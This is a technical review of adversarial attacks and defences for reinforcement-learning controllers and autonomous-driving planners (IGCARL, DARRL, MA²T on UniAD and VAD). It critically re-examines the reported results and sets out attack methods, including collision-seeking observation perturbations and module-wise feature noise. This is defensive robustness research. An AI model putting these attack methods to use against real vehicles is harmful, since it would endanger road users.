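Several policies that performed very well without an attacker lost nearly all their return under attack. On Walker2d, the SA penalty kept a return of 401, compared with 2,908 in the 2021 test. Better attackers explain only part of that drop, because Andam and colleagues also rewrote the training code, used a newer version of the simulator and favoured policies with a high return without an attacker. They also tested each method on its own, whereas earlier work had added the SA penalty to WocaR. With the penalty restored, WocaR did well on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so the 2020 penalty remains a useful addition to other methods, though it is unreliable alone.

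Advis, the first paper's method, estimates the return under attack from runs recorded without an attacker. For each recorded action, it computes how likely the policy would have been to take that action under the worst perturbation. It then gives more weight to runs that an attacker would make more likely. Advis needs no second network or extra runs, and its estimate includes the effects of many perturbations in a row, whereas the penalty is computed for each state separately.

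The RaC methods in the companion paper adjust the penalty's weight during training. The developer sets a tolerable loss, for example 20% of the clean return, and the weight rises while the estimated loss exceeds this tolerance and falls otherwise. RaC-SA applies this to the SA penalty. RaC-Radial adds a term for how good the policy's actions would be under the worst perturbation. The actual loss can still exceed the tolerance, as when RaC-Radial lost 43% on Hopper with a tolerance of 20%.

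No method did best on all three robots. On Hopper, even the best return under attack, 1,569, was less than half the SA-trained policy's return without an attacker. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,333 for RaC-Radial on Walker2d under its worst attack.

Other recent defences change the observation or the choice of action. Luu and colleagues replace each state with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the true and false states often become the same input. As in the earlier rounding example, however, a small perturbation near a boundary between two entries can become a large one. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied a defence that tracks every state consistent with what the policy has seen and done, then picks the action with the best worst case. In a small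 grid world, using the worst case during learning added the smaller gain, so most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing cautiously at test time. That search slows every decision, which is a problem for a car because it must react quickly.

### From walking robots to cars

None of the papers that introduced SA-PPO, ATLA, Advis or the RaC methods tested them on driving. Zhang and colleagues use a car with a faulty GPS to explain the problem, but their experiments are on robots and Atari games. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) compared the penalty with plain adversarial training on other control tasks, in five simulated environments with safety limits. It found that the penalty reduced the safety violations caused by an attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection.

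The budgets don't transfer easily to cars. The MuJoCo tests rescaled the state and allowed the same change to every number in it. If distances to other cars had a standard deviation of 20 m, a budget of 0.075 standard deviations would let an attacker misreport each distance by up to 1.5 m, while the same budget might allow only a trivial error in speed. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead gives each number its own limit, which can change with the state, and retests SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR with these limits. This would suit a car better, because its sensors measure some things far more accurately than others.

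As with pixel noise, a policy that ignores a 1.5 m error in an observation may also ignore a real 1.5 m difference, which can determine whether a turn is safe. A walking robot that responds a little late usually loses some speed, while a car may hit something, so the small performance losses on Hopper and Walker2d without perturbations are poor evidence of how much worse a policy would drive.

Separate work, including IGCARL (*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025), has applied observation attacks to driving policies. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) gives the attacker a limited number of perturbations per drive. The attacker sees the true state, the action the policy would take without an attack and the number of attacks remaining, and it learns to save them for moments when an error would cause a safety failure. Its reward depends on causing such failures, while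 the policy's reward also covers ordinary driving, so the game is no longer zero-sum. This is closer to a real attack on a car than the MuJoCo setting, where the attacker alters every observation and can succeed by merely slowing the robot down.

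## A left-turn policy trained against an adversary that seeks collisions

A car turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow has to judge whether the next gap is long enough. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Junchao Fan and colleagues, describes a policy that learned this turn in simulation while a second learned policy, the adversary, gave it false distances and speeds for the cars around it. The adversary earned a reward only when the car crashed. The method is called intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning (IGCARL). At the largest perturbation budget in the main test, the IGCARL policy completed 87.2% of its turns, while DARRL, the strongest earlier method tested, completed 68.2%.

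### Slowing the car instead of crashing it

IGCARL addresses three criticisms of earlier adversarial training, one of which concerns the adversary's reward. Most adversaries receive the exact negative of the driver's reward, which makes training a zero-sum game. A driving reward usually covers progress and comfort as well as safety, so the adversary can do well without causing a crash. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, had already noted that such attacks may only make the car brake or accelerate abruptly. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives an example that uses a hostile car instead of a false observation. Without causing a crash, the hostile car forces the policy's car off the centre of its lane and blocks its progress, so the reward stops growing.

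Under the reward used in the IGCARL experiment, a zero-sum adversary can do better by keeping the car stationary than by crashing it. The driver's reward at each step is its speed divided by 15 m/s, minus 1 if it crashes, and a drive lasts at most 30 steps. At 13 m/s, the driver receives 0.87 per step. Its total is about 12 if the adversary causes a crash at step 15 and the drive ends there, but zero if the adversary keeps the car stationary throughout.

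IGCARL's adversary earns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, regardless of the car's speed. Its rewards and the car's no longer cancel out, so the game is called general-sum.

### Attacks that pay off later

Many adversaries also choose each perturbation only for its immediate effect, such as the largest possible change in acceleration. In driving, the harm often comes later. Suppose false observations make a car accelerate by an extra 1 m/s² for two seconds as it approaches the junction. It is then 2 m ahead of where it would have been and 2 m/s faster. If it keeps the extra speed, it is 8 m ahead after another three seconds, which may be enough to hit an oncoming car that it would otherwise have passed behind.

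*STA* (2026) makes the same criticism of attacks on reinforcement learning in general, saying that they perturb each observation independently. This is too broad, because the learned attackers that made walking robots fall were trained to maximize the damage over a whole run, as was PA-AD, the two-stage attack introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). IGCARL's adversary works in much the same way, except that PA-AD's reward is the negative of the victim's. The criticism fits driving research better, since several defences there used one-step attacks in training.

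### Drivers that forget ordinary traffic

The remaining complaint is that a driver trained on false observations can drift away from good driving in clean traffic. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer had seen this in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where an adversary disturbed a car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum on an empty three-lane road. Under zero-sum training, the driver could become too cautious or fail to recover from early failures. It could also overfit, because the adversary nearly always used the largest disturbance allowed. They gave the adversary a bonus for staying below that limit, so their game wasn't zero-sum either.

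*ARC* (2021) found a similar problem when the car in front was adversarial. The policy either became overcautious or lost its ability to follow a normal car. Adding a loss term during training prevented this.

### DARRL and its predecessors

DARRL comes from a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that had worked on false observations since at least 2022. In *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for a simulated motorway. It received 16 numbers about its own car and six neighbours, and chose whether to keep its lane or move left or right. The attacker multiplied the observation by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and added an offset of up to 0.05. It searched for the values that changed the policy's action probabilities most, using Bayesian optimization, which chooses each trial with a statistical model fitted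 to the earlier ones. The policy learned to maximize its reward while keeping that change below a limit.

The results show that the size of the change in a policy's actions is a poor measure of danger. Under attack in normal traffic, the new policy's action probabilities changed about a hundredth as much as those of ordinary PPO, but it averaged 0.55 collisions compared with 0.30 for PPO. In dense traffic, it averaged 1.40 compared with 1.80. Both differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the new policy wasn't measurably safer than PPO.

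The group's next method, for merging from a motorway on-ramp, used an adversary that plans ahead but kept the zero-sum reward, according to the comparison in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. He, Huang and Lv (2024) followed a year later with DARRL, described in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*. Its attacker looks for false observations that cause safety violations such as collisions. The driver maximizes its return while keeping both the change in its policy and the safety cost under attack within set bounds. They tested it on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection.

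DARRL had therefore already replaced the zero-sum attacker and constrained the driver. IGCARL's main addition is an adversary that seeks collisions over many steps, whereas DARRL's attacker considers only one. In the same comparison, DARRL is also listed as lacking stable performance in clean traffic, but the evidence is weak. DARRL completed 98.5% of clean turns with a standard deviation of 3.35 points. Five training runs would give these figures if four never crashed and one crashed on 7.5% of its turns.

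### From a target acceleration to a false observation

In the left-turn experiment, the driver observes its own speed and heading, and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the nearest car in each of six positions around it. It controls only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². Each step of an attacked drive goes as follows:

1. The adversary receives the true observation $o$ and picks a target acceleration $a^{\text{adv}}$, for example full acceleration while an oncoming car is close.
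2. A gradient search finds a change $\delta$ that brings the driver's output $\pi(o+\delta)$ as near as possible to the target.
3. The driver receives $o+\delta$ and acts on it, while the real cars stay where they are.
4. The adversary earns 1 if there is a collision.

The search in step 2 approximately solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(a^{\text{adv}}-\pi(o+\delta)\big)^2$$

by taking 50 signed-gradient steps of size $\epsilon/50$. (The printed update adds the gradient, which would push the driver away from the target. A later paper from the same group subtracts it, so this is presumably a misprint.)

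Splitting the attack in two makes it easier to learn, because the adversary only has to choose one number with a clear physical meaning, and the gradient search sets the two dozen numbers in the observation.

The adversary learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also rewards a policy for varying its actions. SAC estimates each action's Q-value, the total reward expected after taking it. Because the adversary's only reward is 1 for a collision, its Q-value is roughly the probability of a crash, with later crashes counting slightly less. At a discount factor of 0.99, a certain crash 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86. The Q-value also includes the bonus for varied actions, so it isn't an exact probability.

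### Two limits on the driver

The driver trains in the presence of this adversary and maximizes its own reward under two constraints. With $o'=o+\delta$ for the false observation, they are

$$C_1=\mathbb E\big[\min_i Q_i^{\text{adv}}(o,\pi(o))\big]\le 0.01,\qquad C_2=\mathbb E\big[(\pi(o)-\pi(o'))^2\big]\le 0.01.$$

The collision-risk constraint, $C_1$, counteracts drift by using the adversary's estimate of crash risk to rule out dangerous actions that the driver would take if it saw the road correctly. The consistency constraint, $C_2$, limits how much the false observation changes the driver's acceleration. It resembles the penalty in SA-PPO, but uses the adversary's false observation instead of searching for the one that changes the action most. If acceleration is on a scale from −1 to 1, the limit allows a typical change of 0.76 m/s².

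Lagrange multipliers turn these constraints into penalties with adjustable weights. The driver maximizes

$$\text{expected return}-\lambda_1(C_1-0.01)-\lambda_2(C_2-0.01),$$

and after each update, $\lambda_k$ rises by 0.00005 times the amount by which $C_k$ exceeds its limit. Once the driver satisfies the constraint, the weight falls again, though never below zero, much as in the RaC methods.

These weights change very slowly. If $\lambda_2$ starts at zero and $C_2$ stays at 0.05, five times its limit, each update adds two millionths to the weight. Training lasts 3,000 drives of at most 30 steps, so with one update per step, $\lambda_2$ would end at 0.18 or less. The penalty would be at most about 0.007, negligible next to a return of ten or more. The consistency constraint can only have had much effect if its weight started well above zero or the updates were far more frequent.

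The collision-risk constraint has two weaknesses. First, it uses the lower of two Q-value estimates. SAC normally does this to avoid overestimating rewards, but here the reward is for a crash, so the lower estimate is the less cautious one. Second, the Q-value estimates the risk when the adversary aims for an acceleration, not the risk when the car actually accelerates that way. Against a driver that resists the attack, aiming for full acceleration causes few crashes, so the estimated risk is low even where full acceleration would cause a crash. The constraint therefore becomes less informative as the driver becomes more robust.

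The paper illustrates each constraint with a single scene in which the driver accelerates into another car without the constraint and brakes with it. Its main experiments always include both constraints and the learned adversary, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from planning over many steps.

### Success and speed at the junction

The experiments use the traffic simulator SUMO, where a new car arrives with a probability of 0.5 each second. A turn succeeds if the car reaches its target lane without a collision. The baselines include PPO and SAC without a defence. SAC_Lag adds a safety constraint to SAC, and FNI is a safety method modelled on fear in the brain, but neither accounts for an attacker. Each cell shows the success rate, with the mean speed in m/s in brackets.

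| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% (13.05) | 41.3% (13.17) | 3.5% (13.62) | 1.0% (13.67) |
| SAC | 100% (13.11) | 99.2% (13.09) | 35.4% (13.58) | 6.5% (13.36) |
| SAC_Lag | 100% (13.12) | 98.5% (13.11) | 16.8% (13.56) | 4.8% (12.33) |
| FNI | 100% (12.76) | 90.4% (12.99) | 50.3% (13.45) | 7.0% (13.63) |
| DARRL | 98.5% (12.78) | 97.4% (12.70) | 57.3% (12.67) | 68.2% (13.08) |
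| IGCARL | 100% (12.57) | 96.0% (12.53) | 74.5% (12.71) | 87.2% (12.79) |

At ε = 0.05, the four policies trained without an attacker completed at most 7% of their turns. IGCARL did best at the two larger attack budgets. Its success rate was 19 percentage points higher than DARRL's at ε = 0.05, a relative gain of 27.9%, and 17 points higher at ε = 0.03, a relative gain of 30.1%. The abstract's claim that IGCARL improves success "by at least 27.9%" uses these relative figures and holds only for these two budgets. The gain looks larger when measured by failures, since IGCARL crashed on 12.8% of attacked turns at ε = 0.05, compared with 31.8% for DARRL.

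IGCARL brought no measurable benefit against a small perturbation (ε = 0.01). Plain SAC completed 99.2% of its turns, and SAC_Lag and DARRL also completed more than IGCARL's 96.0%. IGCARL's standard deviation was about 4 points, so it may not be worse than SAC.

The attack made PPO drive faster, as expected from an adversary rewarded only for collisions, but it slowed TD3, another undefended algorithm. At ε = 0.03, TD3's mean speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 m/s. It succeeded on 3.4% of turns and crashed on 45.3%, so about half its drives ended without either. Such an adversary can still end up mostly delaying the car if it can't cause a crash.

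In clean traffic, IGCARL had no collisions and was only slightly slower than SAC_Lag, the fastest policy, with a mean speed 4.2% lower. The paper's text gives the difference as 2.5%. That figure may come from comparing SAC_Lag's clean speed with IGCARL's speed under attack at ε = 0.05, which do differ by 2.5%.

All the clean speeds are high for a left turn. IGCARL's average of 12.57 m/s is about 45 km/h, and taking a bend with a radius of 20 m at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of 7.9 m/s², close to the limit of a tyre's grip. The average includes the approach, so the car may take the bend more slowly, but it clearly doesn't often stop and wait for a gap. A small loss of speed in this simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much adversarial training would slow the car at a real junction.

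### A larger budget that did less harm

IGCARL's success rate rose from 74.5% to 87.2% when the attacker's perturbation budget grew from 0.03 to 0.05, and DARRL's rose from 57.3% to 68.2%. A fixed policy's success rate can't rise with the budget under the best possible attack, because an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can use any perturbation allowed at 0.03 and so can always do at least as much damage.

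One explanation is that a separate policy was trained for each budget, and the one trained at 0.05 is more robust. Each column of the table would then describe a different policy, and the single figure for clean driving would apply to only one of them. The other explanation is that the adversary at 0.05 learned a weak attack. In that case, the 87.2% is too high, and IGCARL's true success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5%.

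The attack may well be weak, since Andam and colleagues needed thousands of separately trained attackers to find the worst one for a walking robot. IGCARL also had an advantage in the test because it faced the same kind of adversary it had trained against, while DARRL had trained against a different kind.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, largely by the same group, gives further reason for doubt. It tested DARRL on the same turn against an attacker that could act in at most five steps per drive. At ε = 0.05, DARRL completed 42.2% of its turns, compared with 68.2% against IGCARL's adversary, which had no such limit. The later version of DARRL was weaker to begin with, completing only 81.7% of turns without an attack. But limiting the number of attacks should make the attacker weaker, so the 26-point drop suggests that the earlier test was too easy. Fan and colleagues had also found that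 a few attacks can have a large effect. Their adversary caused collisions in over 90% of drives with an average of three attacked steps in most settings.

The later paper's method, CARRL, completed 96.3% of turns at ε = 0.03 and 95.6% at 0.05, but only 61.3% at 0.07. These figures can't be compared with IGCARL's, because the attacker was limited and IGCARL wasn't among the baselines. CARRL also gave up more for its robustness, driving 15% slower than PPO in clean traffic.

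CARRL's designers argue that attacking every observation during training leaves the driver too little experience with clean observations, which makes it reckless. When they trained a version of CARRL this way, it crashed more often than the original even under continuous attack, though it completed slightly more turns. The same argument applies to IGCARL, whose adversary perturbs every observation.

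### Other perturbations and changed traffic

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* also follows one attacked drive at ε = 0.05. SAC, SAC_Lag, FNI and DARRL crashed around steps 15 to 20, after the attack had shifted their actions for several steps without immediate harm. IGCARL's actions hardly changed during the first 14 steps, and it didn't crash. This fits the argument about attacks that build up over time, but it is a single drive.

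Two further tests measured only how much a perturbation changed the driver's action. In one, perturbations followed the gradient of the action, with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.1, at five observations from one drive. IGCARL's action changed by less than 0.1 every time. In the other, random noise with a norm of 0.05 changed it by up to 0.15. Random noise of half the size should change the action much less than a gradient-aligned perturbation, so the five observations probably didn't include those where the policy is most sensitive. Both perturbations are also smaller than the main attack allows. That attack can change every number in the observation by 0.05, which for a 26-number observation reaches an ℓ2 norm of 0.25.

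TD3 was the steadiest of the baselines in the gradient test, but the adversary still reduced its success rate to a few per cent. The paper is right that local smoothness doesn't guarantee robustness, and the same caution applies to IGCARL's good result in the same test.

In the changed-traffic test, the policies drove at the same junction with fewer or more cars. At a budget of ε = 0.01, none of them did significantly worse. At 0.03, PPO, SAC and TD3 did worse in denser traffic than in lighter traffic. As the budget grew further, FNI's success rate in dense traffic fell below 10%. IGCARL and DARRL stayed fairly stable. IGCARL's lead was largest at ε = 0.05, at about 10%, which was at most about half its lead in the traffic it had trained in.

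The paper gives the arrival probabilities in these tests as 0.03 and 0.07 per second. At those rates, one car would arrive every 33 or 14 seconds, far less often than in training. The later paper uses 0.3 and 0.7 for the same comparison, and those are probably the intended values.

Either way, the change is mild, because the junction, the other cars' rules and the observation format stay the same. Lechner's networks failed in autumn because the road looked different, but a policy that receives a list of distances gets no information about the road's appearance.

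### Who could carry out this attack?

IGCARL's adversary alters the numbers that describe up to six neighbouring cars and the car's own speed and heading, rather than any pixels. The attacker must be able to intercept these numbers inside the car, read the driving policy's gradients and run 50 gradient steps before each decision. This is a white-box attack, unlike the 2024 attack by Fan and colleagues, who assumed the adversary could access only the policy's observations and actions.

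The effect of a budget of ε = 0.05 again depends on how the policy scales its inputs. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* includes neighbours up to 200 m away. If distances enter the policy as fractions of that range, the adversary can misreport each one by 10 m at ε = 0.05 and by 2 m at ε = 0.01. An oncoming car at 13 m/s covers 10 m in about 0.8 seconds, enough to turn a safe gap into a collision. If speeds enter as fractions of 15 m/s, ε = 0.05 allows an error of only 0.75 m/s.

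IGCARL's adversary is stronger than a real attacker in that it can adjust each number in the list separately. Someone who attacks a camera or a lidar can't do this, because the perception system produces the whole list and its errors tend to be correlated. But IGCARL's adversary is also weaker, because it can only shift the reported position of an oncoming car by a limited amount. An attack that makes the perception system miss the car altogether would change the list by far more than that limit, and IGCARL's driver wasn't trained against such an attack.

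## Module-wise adversarial training of the planners UniAD and VAD

IGCARL's driving policy receives a finished list of nearby cars, so its attacker can only falsify that list. UniAD and VAD work out what is around the car from camera images in several stages, and an attacker inside the software could interfere at any stage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA²T) to defend such planners. They divide UniAD into five modules. During training, MA²T adds adversarial noise to the camera images and to the features passed between modules, and it adjusts the weight of each module's loss. On recorded drives from nuScenes, MA²T cut UniAD's path error under PGD by 29% but VAD's by only 4%. Both planners became less accurate on clean images.

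### From six cameras to a path

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, designed UniAD so that every stage serves the final plan. They argued that separately trained stages let errors accumulate, while a network with no intermediate tasks is hard to interpret and offers too little assurance of safety. UniAD first merges the images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of 200 by 200 cells that covers a square about 102 m across. Each cell holds 256 numbers. Five modules then use this grid:

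1. The tracking module keeps a list of numbers, known as a query, for each road user and updates it from frame to frame.
2. The mapping module does the same for lanes, crossings and other parts of the road.
3. The motion module takes both sets of queries and the grid, and predicts several possible paths for each road user. It also produces a query for the car itself.
4. The occupancy module predicts which cells other road users will fill.
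5. The planning module combines the car's own query with the grid and outputs a path for the next three seconds. A separate optimizer then bends the path away from cells that are likely to be occupied.

Hu and colleagues point out that most motion-forecasting models of the time learned from hand-labelled boxes and ready-made maps. UniAD's motion module instead uses the output of UniAD's tracking and mapping modules, including their mistakes. If the tracking module misses a car, the motion module has no query for predicting that car's path, and the optimizer may find no occupied cells to avoid.

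VAD has four modules. According to *VLP* (2024), which adds a language model to both planners, VAD detects objects without tracking them and has no occupancy module. *VAD* (2023) instead describes the scene with vectors, representing a lane boundary as a line of points and each road user by a predicted motion. During training, three constraints penalize plans that come too close to another road user, cross the edge of the road or go against the lane direction. No optimizer corrects the path afterwards, so any change to VAD's planned path reaches the controller directly.

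### How fragile the planners are without a defence

*RobustE2E*, largely by the same group at Beihang University, tested UniAD and an older planner, ST-P3, which has one task each for perception, prediction and planning. It ran six white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.2, using five steps for the iterative ones. It also tested 17 kinds of natural corruption, each at five severity levels. The collision rate in the table is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

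| Input | UniAD path error | UniAD collisions | ST-P3 path error | ST-P3 collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| FGSM | 2.05 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.51% |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 2.41 m | 1.98% | 3.05 m | 0.56% |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 1.26 m | 0.39% | 1.70 m | 0.43% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.22 m | 0.00% | 1.56 m | 0.26% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 2.33 m | 1.14% | 3.37 m | 1.15% |
| Module-wise attack | 2.68 m | 1.52% | 5.46 m | 6.67% |
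| Natural noise | 1.30 m | 0.31% | 4.07 m | 4.12% |
| Blur | 1.30 m | 0.77% | 3.28 m | 1.67% |
| Weather | 1.32 m | 0.79% | 2.26 m | 0.31% |
| Digital distortion | 1.27 m | 0.24% | 2.50 m | 0.98% |

Path error and collisions don't always rise together. FGSM nearly doubled UniAD's path error but caused no collisions, while blur raised the error by only 0.2 m and caused some.

*RobustE2E* concludes that natural corruptions are much less dangerous than attacks. That holds for UniAD, but natural noise damaged ST-P3 more than PGD did. UniAD's path error rose by less than ST-P3's, from which the paper also concludes that planners with many cooperating tasks are more robust. However, the two planners differ in too many other ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

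The FGSM attack on ST-P3 appears to have failed. It left the perception score at 38.11%, the same as on clean images, while the five-step version with the same budget cut it to 9.75%. A single step is weaker than five, but it should have some effect.

### Why one module's loss is a poor target

The obvious way to train a planner adversarially is to pick a loss, such as the tracking loss, and find noise that raises it. *RobustE2E* tested the effect of such noise by adding it at one point in UniAD at a time, to raise either the loss of a nearby module or the planning loss. Noise aimed at nearby modules increased the error in predicted motion by 2.32 m on average, compared with 0.19 m for noise aimed at planning. But noise aimed at planning did more harm to the planned path.

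A small example shows how an attack can hurt one module and help the next. Suppose a tracker reports the distances to the car ahead and the car behind, and both are 0.5 m too long. Changing the image by $\delta$, with a budget of 0.2, adds $2\delta$ to the error ahead and subtracts $6\delta$ from the error behind. The planner uses only the distance ahead, so its own error equals the error ahead. With squared losses, one step of FGSM gives:

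| Loss the attacker raises | Gradient | Change δ | Planning error | Error behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | −4 | −0.2 | 0.1 m | 1.7 m |
| Planning | +2 | +0.2 | 0.9 m | −0.7 m |
| Tracking + planning | −2 | −0.2 | 0.1 m | 1.7 m |
| Tracking + 3 × planning | +2 | +0.2 | 0.9 m | −0.7 m |

The attack on tracking more than triples the error upstream of planning but improves the plan. A planner trained on such images would learn from unusually easy cases. Attacking only the planning loss, however, could leave UniAD's tracking and forecasting fragile in ways that matter in other scenes.

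MA²T targets the combined loss of all the modules. The third row shows that a large loss that has little to do with planning can determine the direction of the attack. In the last row, a larger weight on planning reverses that direction, so whether the combined loss produces useful training examples depends on the weights.

### Noise at every module's input

The group had first built the noise as an attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, treat the planner as a chain of modules. If $Z_0$ is the set of camera images and $Z_i$ the output of module $F_i$, the attacked planner computes

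$$Z_i=F_i(Z_{i-1}+\delta_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

UniAD's motion module takes input from both tracking and mapping, so Wang and colleagues add noise in five places: the images, the queries for road users, the queries for map elements, the predicted motion of road users, and the query for the car itself. They leave out the occupancy map because only the final optimizer uses it, and gradients can't pass through that optimizer.

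All five noises start at random values within the budget. In each of $k$ rounds the attacker runs the whole planner, adds up the five modules' losses and updates every noise at once:

$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_i+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt k}\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta_i}\sum_j L_j\Big).$$

Wang and colleagues also subtract a small penalty on the size of the noise. With $k=10$, each step is about a third of the budget, so a noise value can go from one limit to the other in seven steps. Noise on an intermediate feature can affect only the modules after it, so its gradient comes only from their losses.

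In the two-module example, the attacker can now also add noise $\gamma$, again of up to 0.2, to the distance that the tracker passes to the planner. This noise affects only the planning loss, and its gradient is +1, so $\gamma$ becomes +0.2. With equal weights, the image noise is still −0.2 and the planning error is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3 m, less than the 0.5 m without an attack. With planning weighted three times as heavily, both noises increase the planning error, which reaches 1.1 m. Adding noise between modules makes the training cases harder for the planner, but with some weights the attack can still reduce the planning error.

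Wang and colleagues compared the module-wise attack with two attacks that change only the images, by up to 8 brightness levels. UniAD's path error was 1.09 m on clean input, 1.31 m with a single pattern for all images, and 2.90 m with noise computed for each set of images. The module-wise attack raised the error to 5.37 m and the collision rate from 0.32% to 4.33%.

In *RobustE2E*, the module-wise attack had a much smaller advantage on UniAD, at 2.68 m compared with 2.33 m for PGD on the images. However, the paper's experiment with noise at one point at a time supports training on internal features. Noise on the road-user queries damaged the plan more than noise on the images did, even though image noise did more damage to the motion and occupancy predictions.

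MA²T brings this noise into training. In outline, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta,\delta^*)\Big],$$

where $\delta^*$ is the noise the attack finds for the current weights $\theta$, and $w_i$ is the importance of module $i$'s loss. Dinashi's simpler approach of training only the weakest module suits a system with two networks and one clear weak point better than a planner whose modules all feed one another.

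### Changing the weights as training proceeds

The module losses measure different things, such as misplaced boxes, inaccurate lanes and the planned path's distance from the human driver's, and they fall at different speeds. With fixed weights, one module may dominate the training while another barely improves. MA²T adjusts the weights according to the accumulated drop in each module's loss over training, a method Zhang and colleagues call dynamic weight accumulation adaptation.

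An older rule from multi-task learning, dynamic weight averaging, shows the arithmetic in its simplest form. It compares each module's loss in the last two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and sets

$$r_i=\frac{L_i(t-1)}{L_i(t-2)},\qquad w_i=\frac{n\,e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

for $n$ modules. Suppose the tracking loss has fallen from 2.0 to 1.0 and the planning loss from 1.0 to 0.9. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.9, and the new weights are 0.80 for tracking and 1.20 for planning. The module that improved less now counts for more. Because the rule uses ratios, it doesn't matter that one loss is in metres and another is not.

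This rule uses only the previous two epochs, so one noisy epoch can change the weights sharply. Accumulating the changes, as MA²T does, should make the weights steadier.

Balancing progress across modules is a reasonable training aim, but it does not ensure safety. A loss may fall slowly because the module needs more training, or because the task is hard and more training would help little. If the mapping loss stalls because mapping is hard, a rule like the one above still moves weight from planning to mapping. In the two-module example, the weight of 3 made the attack harmful because it favoured the loss that determines how the car drives, not because it made the modules' progress more equal.

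### Path errors on nuScenes

One epoch of MA²T on UniAD takes about a day because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the whole planner. At this speed, the 20 epochs of UniAD's original end-to-end training would take nearly three weeks.

| Planner and input | Without defence | With MA²T |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, clean | 1.08 m | 1.28 m |
| UniAD, PGD (ℓ∞) | 2.43 m | 1.72 m |
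| VAD, clean | 0.73 m | 1.08 m |
| VAD, PGD (ℓ∞) | 0.93 m | 0.89 m |

The attack added 1.35 m to the original UniAD's path error but only 0.44 m to that of the version trained with MA²T, though MA²T also raised the error on clean images by 0.20 m. If path error were a fair measure of harm, MA²T would reduce total harm once attackers hit more than about 22% of drives. For VAD, MA²T raised the clean error by 0.35 m and lowered the error under attack by only 0.04 m, so attackers would have to hit 90% of drives before it reduced total harm.

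Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 5% to 10% over common forms of adversarial training, across white-box and black-box attacks. However, simpler adversarial training did better in some of the tests.

UniAD's public configuration may also limit what adversarial training can achieve. It freezes the image network and the module that builds the bird's-eye view during end-to-end training. A defence that keeps this setting can only train the later modules to handle distorted features, not make the image network less sensitive to noise, much as with Lechner's first gesture classifier, where only the last few layers were retrained.

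The path errors for UniAD and VAD aren't comparable either. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* notes that the two planners' developers calculate them differently. UniAD's method takes the error at exactly one, two and three seconds, while VAD's averages the errors at all the points up to each of those times. For a path whose error grows steadily from 0.2 m at half a second to 1.2 m at three seconds, the first method gives an average of 0.8 m and the second 0.5 m. If Zhang and colleagues kept each planner's own method, as the clean figures suggest, VAD's lower numbers don't mean that it plans better.

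### A planner that does better under attack

The defended VAD has a path error of 1.08 m on clean images and 0.89 m under PGD, and several other attacks also reduced its error. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so the worst-case error is at least 1.08 m, and PGD didn't produce the worst case. By the same reasoning, the original VAD's worst-case error is at least 0.93 m. Both figures are only lower bounds, so the experiment doesn't establish which version would do worse against the best attack.

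There are at least two possible explanations. Training on attacked images may have made clean images less familiar to the model than attacked ones, which would explain why the clean error rose so much. The attack may also be raising the wrong loss, as in the two-module example. Something similar happened to ST-P3 without any defence, when PGD with an ℓ2 budget made its perception worse but slightly reduced its path error, from 1.584 to 1.556 m.

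VAD's plans may also depend too little on its cameras for this test to be informative. In Li and colleagues' test, blank images raised its path error by 24%, only slightly less than the 27% increase PGD caused in the undefended VAD here. The two tests used different versions of VAD, but if an attack does about as much harm as switching off the cameras, a defence can prevent little harm.

An attacker who knew about MA²T would drop the other modules' losses and target only the planned path, using more steps and several random starts to rule out gradient masking. Against UniAD, the attacker would also have to account for the final optimizer, whose effect on the path is missing from the gradient. One way is to replace the optimizer during the attack with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through.

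### How large is a budget of 0.2?

MA²T's budget of 0.2 could allow very different changes to an image, depending on the scale of the pixel values. UniAD's public configuration subtracts the average brightness from each pixel and doesn't rescale the result, so the network's input still spans 255 levels. If the budget applies to that input, the attacker may change each pixel by a fifth of one brightness level, a fortieth of what Wang and colleagues allowed in their earlier attack. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so such a small change would be lost when the car's software saved the image. The attacker would have to add it after the software converted the image to decimals.

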